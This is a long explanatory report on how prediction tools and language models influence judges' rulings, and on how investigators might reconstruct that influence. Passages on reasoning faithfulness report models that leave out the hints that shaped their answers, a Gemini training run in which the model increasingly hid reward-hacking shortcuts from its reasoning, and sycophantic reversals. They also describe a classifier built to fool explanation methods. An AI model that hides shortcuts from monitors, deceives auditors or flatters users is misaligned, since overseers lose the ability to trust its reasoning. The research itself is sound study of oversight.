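Trials usually assume that showing a judge a score in one case has no effect on the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* questions this assumption. In its models, judges might respond more to scores they see often, respond less when the tool labels too many people high risk because they can't act on every warning, or lose trust in the tool after seeing it make mistakes.

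Frequent exposure to a tool's scores could increase the tool's effect on a judge's rulings, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 50 of every 100 defendants and the judge alone would detain 30, a difference of 20. Suppose also that the judge gives way in 20% of disagreements when half the cases carry a score, and in 30% when all of them do. A trial that shows the score in half the cases would find that it adds 4 detentions per 100 defendants scored (20% of 20). Once the court uses the score in every case, the score would add 6 (30% of 20).

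If the judge instead tires of warnings, the trial overestimates the effect the tool will have once it is used in every case. With scores in only half the cases, the judge sees fewer warnings than in full use and responds more to each one.

The paper tested how large such errors could be by dividing the Dane County cases among imaginary judges who behaved as the models predict. Changing which judges saw the scores altered the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. Because the tenfold figure comes from assumed behaviour, and only 154 of the 1,891 defendants were non-white women, it is more a warning about the method than an estimate of the error in Dane County.

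Imai and colleagues tested for influence between cases and found none that was statistically significant. But their test varied the order of the cases while keeping the share of cases with a score at one half, so it could not have detected whether a judge's habits depended on that share.

One remedy is to give some judges the score in all their cases and others in none. This takes many judges, because with only two, researchers could not tell the tool's effect from an ordinary difference between the two people.

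### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with a language model in a court system. The experiment assigned the tool by judge. The researchers worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges. It combines a search of 129,235 rulings and statutes with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which is much weaker than current models. The 1,559 participating judges, about half the country's trial judges, had volunteered and were randomly assigned to three groups. The platform recorded every login and prompt.

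| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | (comparison group) | (comparison group) |

Training clearly affected use, but in a later survey, 55% of judges in the control group said they used generative AI frequently, presumably through products other than JudgeGPT. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges would have used anyway.

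The main result is that in a district where about 20% of judges had the tool and the training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with no such judges, a rise of 6.3% over the average. Pakistan publishes case totals by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with more and fewer judges from the first wave of training, in March 2024, rather than comparing the three groups directly. The court data end in 2024, before the control group began its course in 2025. A district's share of trained judges also depends partly on how many volunteered, and districts with keener judges might already have been speeding up. The earlier years show little sign of this, but the evidence is weaker than a direct comparison of judges would be.

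The trial provides much less evidence about outcomes. Appeals fell by about 0.15 from an average of 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, a change that is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. Higher courts have decided too few of the appeals so far to show whether they reverse more of these rulings. The appeal rate could also stay steady if changes in outcomes cancelled each other out, and the main results don't include how often each side won.

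To study reasoning, the team collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through their courses. Detection software classed 15% of the text in the control group's later opinions as AI-generated, and the estimate was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who had both JudgeGPT and the training. Length, readability and the number of legal authorities cited did not clearly change. Another language model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions, and rated the later ones better 59% of the time for trained JudgeGPT users and 42% for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's ratings matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about 71% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers' ratings matched each other.

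These measures describe the finished text. A detector may suggest that a model wrote a paragraph, but it can't show whether the judge had already settled on the argument.

The working judges' chat logs come closer to showing what caused rulings. In nearly 60% of prompts, the judge asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted text to match it, much like the judge in the detention case. Another fifth involved what Mehmood and colleagues call "substantive AI delegation", in which the judge handed over work such as assessing the right decision, producing the reasoning or writing an order with little guidance. That figure is a share of prompts, not rulings, and a few frequent users could account for much of it. A judge may also ask a model what to decide and then reject its answer.

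A trial designed to measure a draft's influence could give judges the same file with a draft for detention, a draft for release or no draft, and then compare the orders they signed. The researchers could ask half the judges to record a decision before opening the draft, to separate its effect on the outcome from its effect on the reasons. Mehmood and colleagues instead let judges choose when to use the tool and for what, which is realistic but mixes the effects of different uses.

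### Summaries and highlights

Nielsen and colleagues ran a more controlled test, with 206 law students instead of judges. The students had to find particular passages in legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and judge the quality of each complaint. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI-highlighted passages, some saw both, and some saw neither.

Highlighting cut the time by about 30% with no measurable loss of quality. The summary made no difference to speed or quality. Students who had both were faster than those with no help, but slower than those who had only the highlights. In an earlier test, similar highlighting cut the time two specialists took to check AI summaries from 148 to 83 seconds per document.

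The students found what the researchers had asked them to find, but this is a limited test of what a tool might lead someone to miss. A judge reading a detention file isn't told what to look for. If the tool highlighted the missed court date but not the hospital letter, a faster reader might never reach the letter, even if average quality across many files stayed the same. To detect this, an experiment would have to plant a decisive document, vary whether the tool marked it, and record who found it and how each participant ruled.

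## What can be learned by explaining the tool's output

An investigator who can't run an experiment on the judge can still examine the tool, and can sometimes find out exactly why it labeled the 23-year-old "high risk" or why the draft rested on the missed court date. But a tool's output is only one input to a ruling. Someone could work out precisely how the man's score reached six points and still not know whether the judge looked at it. A full account of how the language model wrote its page and a half would not reveal that the judge had already decided on detention.

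An explanation can show what the judge would have been responding to if the tool's label influenced the ruling. For instance, if the label was based on a recording error, any influence it had on the ruling came from that error.

### Scores that anyone can check

The Public Safety Assessment turns its nine facts into one score for missing court and another for a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violence. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, four of the nine facts count towards the score for missing court. The points for each come from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). If the man in the detention case had no other charge pending, his sum would look like this:

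| Fact | Possible points | The 23-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Any earlier conviction | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 0, 2 or 4 | 2 |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 3 |

A second table converts his total of 3 points to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Without the missed date, he would have 1 point and a score of 2. His second conviction adds nothing, because the tool counts any number of convictions once, and his age doesn't affect this score. A pending charge would have raised his total to 4 points but left his score at 4. This explanation of the score is complete and faithful, and anyone can work it out by hand.

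The sum doesn't show why a recent missed court date is worth two points. Christopher Lowenkamp, a researcher quoted by Stanford Law School (2019), said the weights came from a statistical model and that rounding made them easier to use. The man would get the two points even if he had missed court because he was in hospital.

Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must show the results for all nine facts on every report, so an investigator who has the report can check the arithmetic. The document also forbids scoring by hand, which should make mistakes in the sum rare. A wrong entry seems more likely, such as a missed court date that belongs to someone else with the same name.

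Judges often see a recommendation as well as the scores. Each jurisdiction writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release, so two defendants with identical scores could get different recommendations in different counties. Explaining a recommendation therefore also requires the version of the local table that applied when the recommendation was made.

### Methods for tools that nobody can read

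Some tools don't allow this kind of check. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments*, from the US association of pretrial services agencies, quotes a 2018 study's complaint that the owner of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, refuses to share the tool's factors and weights. Other tools use formulas so large that publishing them wouldn't help. Researchers have developed several methods that explain such a tool by changing its inputs and seeing how its output changes.

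Suppose an opaque tool estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court and labels anyone at 40% or more "high risk". An investigator can't see the formula but can enter invented defendants. If everything else about the man stays the same, the tool gives these figures:

| | No missed court date | Missed court date |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 or over | 20% | 30% |
| Under 25 | 25% | 55% |

The man is at 55%. His age and his missed date together add 35 percentage points to the 20% in the top left corner, though separately they would add only 5 and 10. It isn't obvious how much of the 35 points to attribute to the missed date.

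Shapley values divide it by adding the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each fact adds. The missed date adds 10 points if it comes first (from 20% to 30%) and 30 if it comes after his age (from 25% to 55%), so its share is 20. By the same method, the share for his age is 15. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game. For *n* facts, the share of fact *i* is:

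φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the facts in S come before fact *i*. The second is what fact *i* adds to the tool's output when the facts in S are already there.

A local approximation replaces the tool with a simple equation that is roughly right for defendants like this one. The best-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the defendant's data, runs the tool on each and fits an additive equation, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The equation gives about 23 points to the missed date and 18 to his age if each altered fact halves a copy's weight, but 20 and 15 if every copy counts equally. The investigator chooses the weighting, and nothing about the tool determines which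 choice is right.

A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change to the input that would change the output. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, write it as a search for the alternative *x*′ nearest to the real input *x*:

minimise d(*x*, *x*′) subject to f(*x*′) = *y*′

Here f is the tool, *y*′ is the output the investigator wants to reach, and d measures how far apart two inputs are. The man would lose the "high risk" label if he hadn't missed his court date (25%) or if he were 25 (30%). A defence lawyer could therefore truthfully say that he has the label because of his age, and the prosecutor that he has it because he missed court.

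These methods give different results partly because they answer different questions. Shapley values also depend on what value replaces a fact when it is left out. If the investigator compares the man with other defendants under 25 rather than older ones, the missed date gets all of the remaining 30 points. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often give different answers about which facts mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

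A developer could also exploit how these methods work. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real defendants but not on the artificial copies that LIME and a popular Shapley method generate. The explanations therefore pointed to harmless factors.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks courts should not need these methods. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argued that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to an opaque model, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one defendant in ten, and a defendant can't tell whether it is wrong in his case.

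Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful recorded facts. In data from Broward County, Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. A tool with few inputs also leaves fewer places for typing errors and makes them easier to find.

One reply is that this argument doesn't extend to photographs or free text, where large opaque models do much better than readable ones. Where that is true, requiring readable models means accepting more mistakes, which also harm people. Another reply is that people may not benefit from being able to read a model. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, possibly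 because they had too much to look at.

For risk scores, Rudin's argument is the stronger one, because the tools use only a handful of recorded facts and a readable model seems to lose little or no accuracy. The finding about large mistakes concerns people using a model in the moment, while an investigator reconstructing a ruling has time to work through the calculation. But a court that wants a machine to draft text can't follow Rudin's advice, because nobody has built a readable model that writes as well as a large language model.

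### Eight judges and a list of hypothetical changes

Even a correct explanation may not affect the judge who receives it. Yacoby and colleagues interviewed eight sitting judges from two American state court systems that use the Public Safety Assessment, as the judges decided invented cases based on records from an Iowa county. For each defendant, a judge saw the charge, the risk factors, the scores and a recommendation, and chose release conditions while thinking aloud. The researchers then showed the judge a list of single changes to the defendant's record, such as one more missed court date, that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision.

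The judges first took the list as new information about the defendant. Several were baffled that he seemed to have become both more and less risky. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them and kept their original decisions. The second group of four had an interactive lesson beforehand, and nearly all of them could explain the idea back to the researchers. But when given a case, they still misread the lists and then ignored them.

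Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Judges routinely apply the but-for test to what a defendant did, but the lists altered the man's past record, which he could no longer change. One judge did see a use for the lists. If changing a single fact moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would start to doubt the tool's "underlying math".

The study was small, with eight judges, one screen design and no real defendants, but the judges' reactions were strikingly alike. Its results mean that an explanation in the file is poor evidence that the judge understood the score. The explanation could also become a cause of the ruling itself, if a judge mistook a hypothetical conviction in it for a real one and detained someone because of it.

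The interviews also covered how judges use the tool without explanations. One said of its recommendations, "I never look at these." Two others said they relied mainly on the details of the case but also described sometimes deferring to the tool. Another believed that judges had been asked to follow it, although they had been told in training only that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed its recommendations. Yacoby and colleagues warn that judges may understate the tool's influence because they don't notice it or because admitting it would threaten their professional standing.

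### Asking a language model why

If the tool is a language model, an investigator could reopen the conversation and ask, "Why did you rely on the missed court date?" The answer may be correct, but the model would generate it the same way it generated the draft, and it has no log of its earlier computation.

Anthropic researchers showed the difference in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which traced the computation inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly explained their choice of stockings by the knit.

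The reasons a model gives for a legal decision have the same weakness. In one variation of the war crimes experiment, *Judge AI* had GPT-4o evaluate the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. The model now agreed with the conviction more often when the general was sympathetic, the reverse of what the human judges had done, but its reasons never mentioned sympathy.

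Another prompt told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, as real judges do. Its reasons often mentioned the general's remorse but dismissed it, and sympathy indeed had no detectable effect. But precedent no longer seemed to have an effect either, even though 89% of the reasons still cited it. Under the other prompt, the model's reasons had left out a factor that did make a difference.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

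Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model computes its answer partly from this text, so the text can be a cause of the answer, which makes it better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. It can still leave out things that influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always "A", and found that models then chose "A" more often on new questions while giving other reasons. Those models were far weaker than today's and had no special training in reasoning.

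In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers tested models that did have such training. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Other tests from that year are more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. GPT-4o mini systematically contradicted itself on 13% of the pairs, with plausible reasoning each time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned before answering. The evaluation group METR repeated the hint test with hints too complicated to use without working through them in writing, and the models almost always showed that work.

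Written reasoning therefore seems most reliable when a model needs it to reach the answer. A "high risk" label at the top of a file is a very simple clue, so a model could lean towards detention because of it without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Training can make the omissions more frequent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or scoring well on a task without doing it properly, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. As training went on, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of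 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

Even at the start of that run, about one shortcut in nine left no sign in the reasoning. A court that subscribes to a legal research product usually can't know how the developer trained the model behind it. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still outscores all current models on a test of how much models can control what they write in their reasoning. The more control a model has, the less an investigator can assume that its reasoning reflects how it reached the answer. Some products don't show users the reasoning at all.

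### Tracing an output to parts of the prompt

An investigator who still has the prompt can test which parts of it affected the output. ContextCite, a method published by Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues in 2024, repeatedly removes random sentences from the material given to the model and measures how likely the model is to produce the original output from what remains. It then fits an additive equation that gives each sentence a weight. The equation is a local approximation of the model's behavior.

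Suppose the draft in the detention case says that the defendant "cannot be relied on to attend". With the whole file in the prompt, the model assigns that statement a probability of 60%. Removing the police report's sentence about the missed date lowers the probability only to 55%, which makes the sentence look unimportant. But the prosecutor's filing also mentions the missed date, and removing both sentences lowers the probability to 2%. Removing passages one at a time can therefore miss the influence of a fact that appears more than once in the file, just as the but-for test misses a cause when another was sufficient.

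The links that legal AI products print beside their sentences can't replace an explanation of the output. A link takes the reader to a passage that supports the sentence, but it doesn't establish that the model wrote the sentence because of that passage. The model may have written the sentence first and matched it to the passage afterwards.

### Changing one fact and running the model again

Unlike a judge, a language model starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, unless the product supplies it. An investigator can therefore give the model the same file with one fact changed, as many times as necessary. Rerunning the model this way comes closest to observing a counterfactual directly.

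*Judge AI* did this with the war crimes appeal. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions of the case 25 times, using the same 25 seeds (numbers meant to fix the model's random choices) for each version. The published results imply that the model upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs with the precedent that favoured conviction, and in 38 of 50 with the other precedent. It upheld the conviction in 45 of 50 runs with the sympathetic general and in 42 of 50 with the unsympathetic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

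The formula for the probability of necessity gives a much more useful answer for the model than it did for judges. With *p* = 0.98 and *q* = 0.76, the chance that a vote to uphold depended on which precedent the model received is between 0.22 and 0.24. The rates come from repeated runs of the same case, so we don't need to decide which other defendants resemble the general. But with only 50 runs with each precedent, the rates could be off by several percentage points.

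Some other models, including Llama 4 Scout, did respond to sympathy. *Judge AI* suggests that they detected subtle cues that GPT-4o missed because it was given only summaries of the longest documents. This explanation is doubtful because the details about the generals' characters appeared in the agreed facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o received in full.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) applied the same technique to GPT-5, using the car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. A court had valued the injured passenger's pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the question was which state's law applied. Wyoming courts must use the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts must use the law of the state with the closest relationship to the case, which the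 experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, whereas the judges had done so in 52% of cases. Swapping the location of the accident with that of the parties' homes changed its answer every time, but changing whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic never did. Here *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so on these runs the location was certainly necessary for the result. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's flexible test dictates a single answer, so some of the judges' unexpected answers may not have been mistakes. That matters for deciding whether GPT-5 or the judges did better, but it doesn't affect the finding about which facts changed GPT-5's answers.

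A single output can mislead, as the rulings of an older model, GPT-4.1, show. It gave the expected answer every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming, which means it always chose the state where the parties lived. Moving the case to Wyoming revealed that the law of the court made no difference. Anyone who read only the South Dakota rulings would have thought the model was applying South Dakota law.

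Stated reasons were occasionally more revealing than this. GPT-4o wrongly chose Nebraska law in 21 of its South Dakota runs, and in seven of those 21 it cited the lack of a cap. Seventeen judges made the same choice, but none mentioned the cap. They may well have been thinking of it, since judges overall chose the uncapped law more often than the legal rules called for. There were too few judges to be sure.

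### Changing the advocate

An investigator can also vary the arguments while keeping the facts the same. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of differing ability wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Then 20 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

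The advocates argued for randomly assigned sides, so each would have won half the time if advocacy made no difference. Stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the configuration. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to just over 90% of the time. In an evenly balanced case, a 70% win rate would mean that a side's chances fall from 70% to 30% when its stronger advocate is swapped for the weaker one. At least 57% of that side's wins with the stronger advocate would then have depended on the quality of the argument.

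Some of this influence is proper, because judges are supposed to respond to good arguments. When an advocate model also received a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, so legal content seems to matter. But the advantage was small, and it would be hard to tell from one ruling whether an advocate had won because of better arguments or better prose.

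A model can be largely unaffected by the quality of the advocates' arguments and still be influenced by their order. GPT-5 nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, was among the models least affected by argument quality, but it changed its decision in 58% of cases when the two sides appeared in the opposite order. At the other end of the range, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11% of its decisions. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters in almost all the models, because without any arguments the models gave their usual answer in 71% to 97% of runs. That comparison slightly overstates the evidence. A model that gives its usual answer 92% of the time, as one of the Gemini configurations did, could disagree with itself in up to 15% of pairs of identical runs. For that model, chance alone may explain the 11%. Order probably did affect Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed 18% of its decisions, compared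 with up to 6% expected by chance.

Earlier messages in a conversation can matter even more. In another test, models first decided a case without arguments and later received an argument only for the side they had ruled against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision in 11% or 18% of cases, depending on how much reasoning it could do. When the prompt also included its first answer, it reversed in 55% or 66%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. If a judge had argued with the model until it agreed to detention, an investigator who reran only the last message could get a very different result.

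### Running the model again months later

All of these tests work best while the original model, settings and prompt are still available. *Judge AI* later repeated its experiment with the same seeds, and 24 of the 100 outcomes differed, though the overall effects of precedent and sympathy did not change noticeably. Reruns can therefore support a claim about how often a model produces a result, but they can't confirm or refute a particular output. If the model proposes detention for the 23-year-old in 60% of runs, a new run that proposes release doesn't show what the judge saw.

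Turning down the randomness doesn't solve this. Most models have had a temperature setting, which controls how often they select a less probable fragment of text. At zero, they should always select the most probable one. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which several models still gave inconsistent answers to the same legal questions at temperature zero, one of them on up to half the questions. This happens partly because a company's servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. In a 2025 test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

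The temperature setting can also change what a model responds to. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4.1 followed precedent at a temperature of 1.0 but tended to decide against it at 0.7. An investigator who didn't know which setting a legal product used could reach the wrong conclusion about why it recommended an outcome. GPT-5 doesn't let users adjust the temperature.

Companies also replace their models. Suttle and Lillis had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro in their follow-up tests because Google had withdrawn the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro they started with. A newer model may be a poor stand-in because it makes fewer mistakes. On the car accident case, GPT-4o gave the expected answer in 90% of runs and GPT-5 in all of them, so someone who used GPT-5 to check an old GPT-4o draft would probably not reproduce a mistake in the draft.

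Losing the prompt damages the reconstruction most. In the detention case, the judge asked only for reasons to detain the man. An investigator who had only the file might ask the tool whether to detain him, get a recommendation of release, and wrongly infer that the judge had overruled the tool. Trying many plausible prompts helps. If all the resulting drafts rely on the missed court date, the exact wording probably didn't matter. If the drafts vary with the wording, the investigator needs the original prompt, which still exists only if the court or the software company kept it.

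## What records and disclosures reveal about a tool's role

A trace is surviving evidence of how a judge made a ruling, such as a prompt, a draft, a software log or a stray sentence that someone forgot to delete.

A record or disclosure might help show that someone used a tool, what the person asked and the tool returned, what entered the ruling, or what influenced the judge's decision. Readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Suppose the 23-year-old's lawyer proves that a language model wrote nearly every sentence of the detention ruling. That wouldn't show that the model caused his detention, because the judge had decided before opening it.

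### Leftover text and voluntary disclosure

Judges sometimes reveal their use of AI by accident. In a criminal ruling from Esquel, Argentina, the judge left in a chatbot's remark that a section was ready to copy and paste. Such a remark proves that someone used a tool and suggests what they asked for, but it doesn't show where the rest of the ruling came from. Careful proofreading would remove it, so this kind of trace exposes only careless users.

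Other judges disclose their use of AI tools. A Colombian judge ruling on the rights of an autistic person used ChatGPT to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", according to Ámbito Jurídico (2024). If that description is accurate, the tool supplied reasons rather than the outcome. But the description is the judge's own account of the decision, so it has the weaknesses of any self-report.

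Judges also can't disclose what they don't know. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues was unsure about the law clerks' use of AI.

### Invented quotations in the CorMedix opinion

Language models sometimes invent quotations and cases, so an invented quotation in a ruling suggests that someone used a language model. On June 30, 2025, the New Jersey federal judge Julien Neals issued an opinion letting a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix go ahead. Three weeks later, the defence lawyers sent the court a list of errors. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, described them in a letter to Neals. The opinion quoted a statement that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but the cited source doesn't contain those words. It also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that don't contain them.

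Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers wrote. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal she was "almost certain" that AI had caused such errors, because she knew of no judge or clerk who had ever invented a case or a quotation (ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*). She turned out to be right, but no one could tell from the errors alone who had used which tool, or for what purpose.

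In a letter replying to Grassley's questions, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and against the judge's chambers policy. An early draft then went onto the public docket by mistake, before the usual checks. Grassley had asked exactly how anyone had used AI and what had caused each error, but the letter includes neither the intern's prompts nor ChatGPT's answers, so readers can't tell which passages came from the tool.

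The letter also doesn't mention whether Neals had settled on the outcome before the intern started. Scheindlin says most judges discuss each issue with a clerk before the clerk starts drafting, so the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule. If Neals did this, ChatGPT probably affected only the reasons. On August 19, he issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. This is only weak evidence that the outcome did not depend on the errors, because his court had already published the same outcome.

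The withdrawn opinion was itself evidence, but Neals had it removed from public view so that nobody would rely on it. Grassley complained that the corrected opinion never mentioned the first one, and Neals pointed to a footnote that does. A copy of the withdrawn opinion survives as an attachment to the defence lawyers' letter, and the clerk's office keeps another.

An invented quotation in a ruling doesn't always mean the court used AI. A judge could copy one from a lawyer's brief, and people also misattribute quotations without using AI. Charlotin's database of legal decisions about AI-invented material includes some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

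### Guessing who wrote a text

When a ruling contains no obvious mistake, a party who suspects AI use may look for signs of it in the writing. *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, covers *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a man asked a federal court in California to cancel an arbitrator's award in his dispute with the video game company Valve. He argued that the arbitrator had used AI to reach the decision. The award included facts that nobody had presented in the arbitration, including that the children's game Roblox had horror elements. His lawyer's law clerk showed ChatGPT the Roblox paragraph and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. ChatGPT answered that the paragraph's awkward phrasing, redundancy and overgeneralisations suggested AI.

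Valve replied that the only supposed evidence was ChatGPT's opinion of one paragraph. Valve also said that the petition itself attributed a quotation to a nineteenth-century case that doesn't contain it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the words seem to come from an annotation printed with the case in an old volume. The judge dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, because the dispute did not involve more than $75,000, without ruling on whether the arbitrator had used AI.

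ChatGPT's answer was very weak evidence, because ChatGPT has no record of what it wrote for other users, and people in a hurry also write awkward, repetitive paragraphs. The facts from outside the case record were better evidence, because they suggest that the arbitrator got information from somewhere other than the parties. But the source could have been an ordinary web search or the arbitrator's own memory.

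Software built to detect AI text is much more reliable than this, and it has improved. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors, on average, wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Pangram, a newer commercial detector, divides a document into passages, classifies each one and reports what share of the document seems to be AI-written. In a 2025 test of several detectors, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human writing.

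The most relevant test for courts is *Pro Se Automation*, in which Shah and Levy ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 1,600 complaints filed in US federal courts between 2019 and 2026. The Decoder reports that Pangram flagged just one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, although with so few errors the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. The share flagged rose to 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. This method can't measure how many AI-written complaints Pangram missed, because nobody knows which of the later ones were written with AI.

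Other official documents show a similar pattern. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. Scores were near zero in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. Pangram helped fund the study, but Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that people can deliberately evade detectors and that detectors may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. They recommend reporting overall trends rather than making confident claims about single documents.

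A detector's false positive rate matters so much because most rulings are probably still written by humans. Suppose AI drafted 200 of a court's 10,000 rulings, and a detector catches 90% of them, or 180. If it also flags one in 800 of the human-written rulings, it adds about 12 false positives, and 94% of the flagged rulings are AI-drafted. If it flags 2% of the human-written rulings instead, it adds 196 false positives, and more than half of the flagged rulings are human-written.

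Testing paragraphs one at a time makes false alarms more likely. If each of 100 human-written paragraphs independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%. A party who showed the court only the flagged paragraph would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

Even a correct detector result leaves most of a ruling's history unknown. A detector might flag the detention ruling because a model drafted it, or because the judge drafted it and a model rewrote the sentences. One improvement that detectors still need, according to Atkinson and O'Bryan, is the ability to tell drafting from editing. The judge might also have copied a paragraph that the prosecutor's chatbot wrote for the prosecutor's filing.

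### A complete log of the detention ruling

Logs are much better evidence than guesses about style. Suppose the court in the detention case recorded everything that happened on the judge's computer, with these entries:

| Time | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 9:58 | The page marked "high risk" is on the judge's screen for six seconds | That the judge could have seen the label |
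| 10:21 | The judge sends the file to a named model, with a prompt for reasons to detain the defendant | That the judge used the model, and what the judge asked |
| 10:22 | The model returns a page and a half | What the model answered |
| 10:30 | The judge saves a draft with two sentences changed | What the judge altered |
| 10:34 | The judge signs the ruling | What entered the ruling, when compared with the model's answer |

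The log shows who used the model, what the judge asked it for, and how much of its text the judge signed. It also contains what an investigator needs to rerun the prompt. Twelve minutes passed between the model's answer and the signature, which was enough time to read a page and a half, but the judge may not have spent it reading.

None of the log entries establishes what caused the ruling. In the original story, the judge had decided on detention by the time the hearing ended at 10:15. But the log would be identical if the judge had still been undecided at 10:21 and then chose detention because of the draft.

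Recording more wouldn't fully solve this, because no log can include how the judge would have ruled without the tool. The computer also didn't record the judge's thoughts between 10:15 and 10:21, and the judge may not have known which of them affected the ruling.

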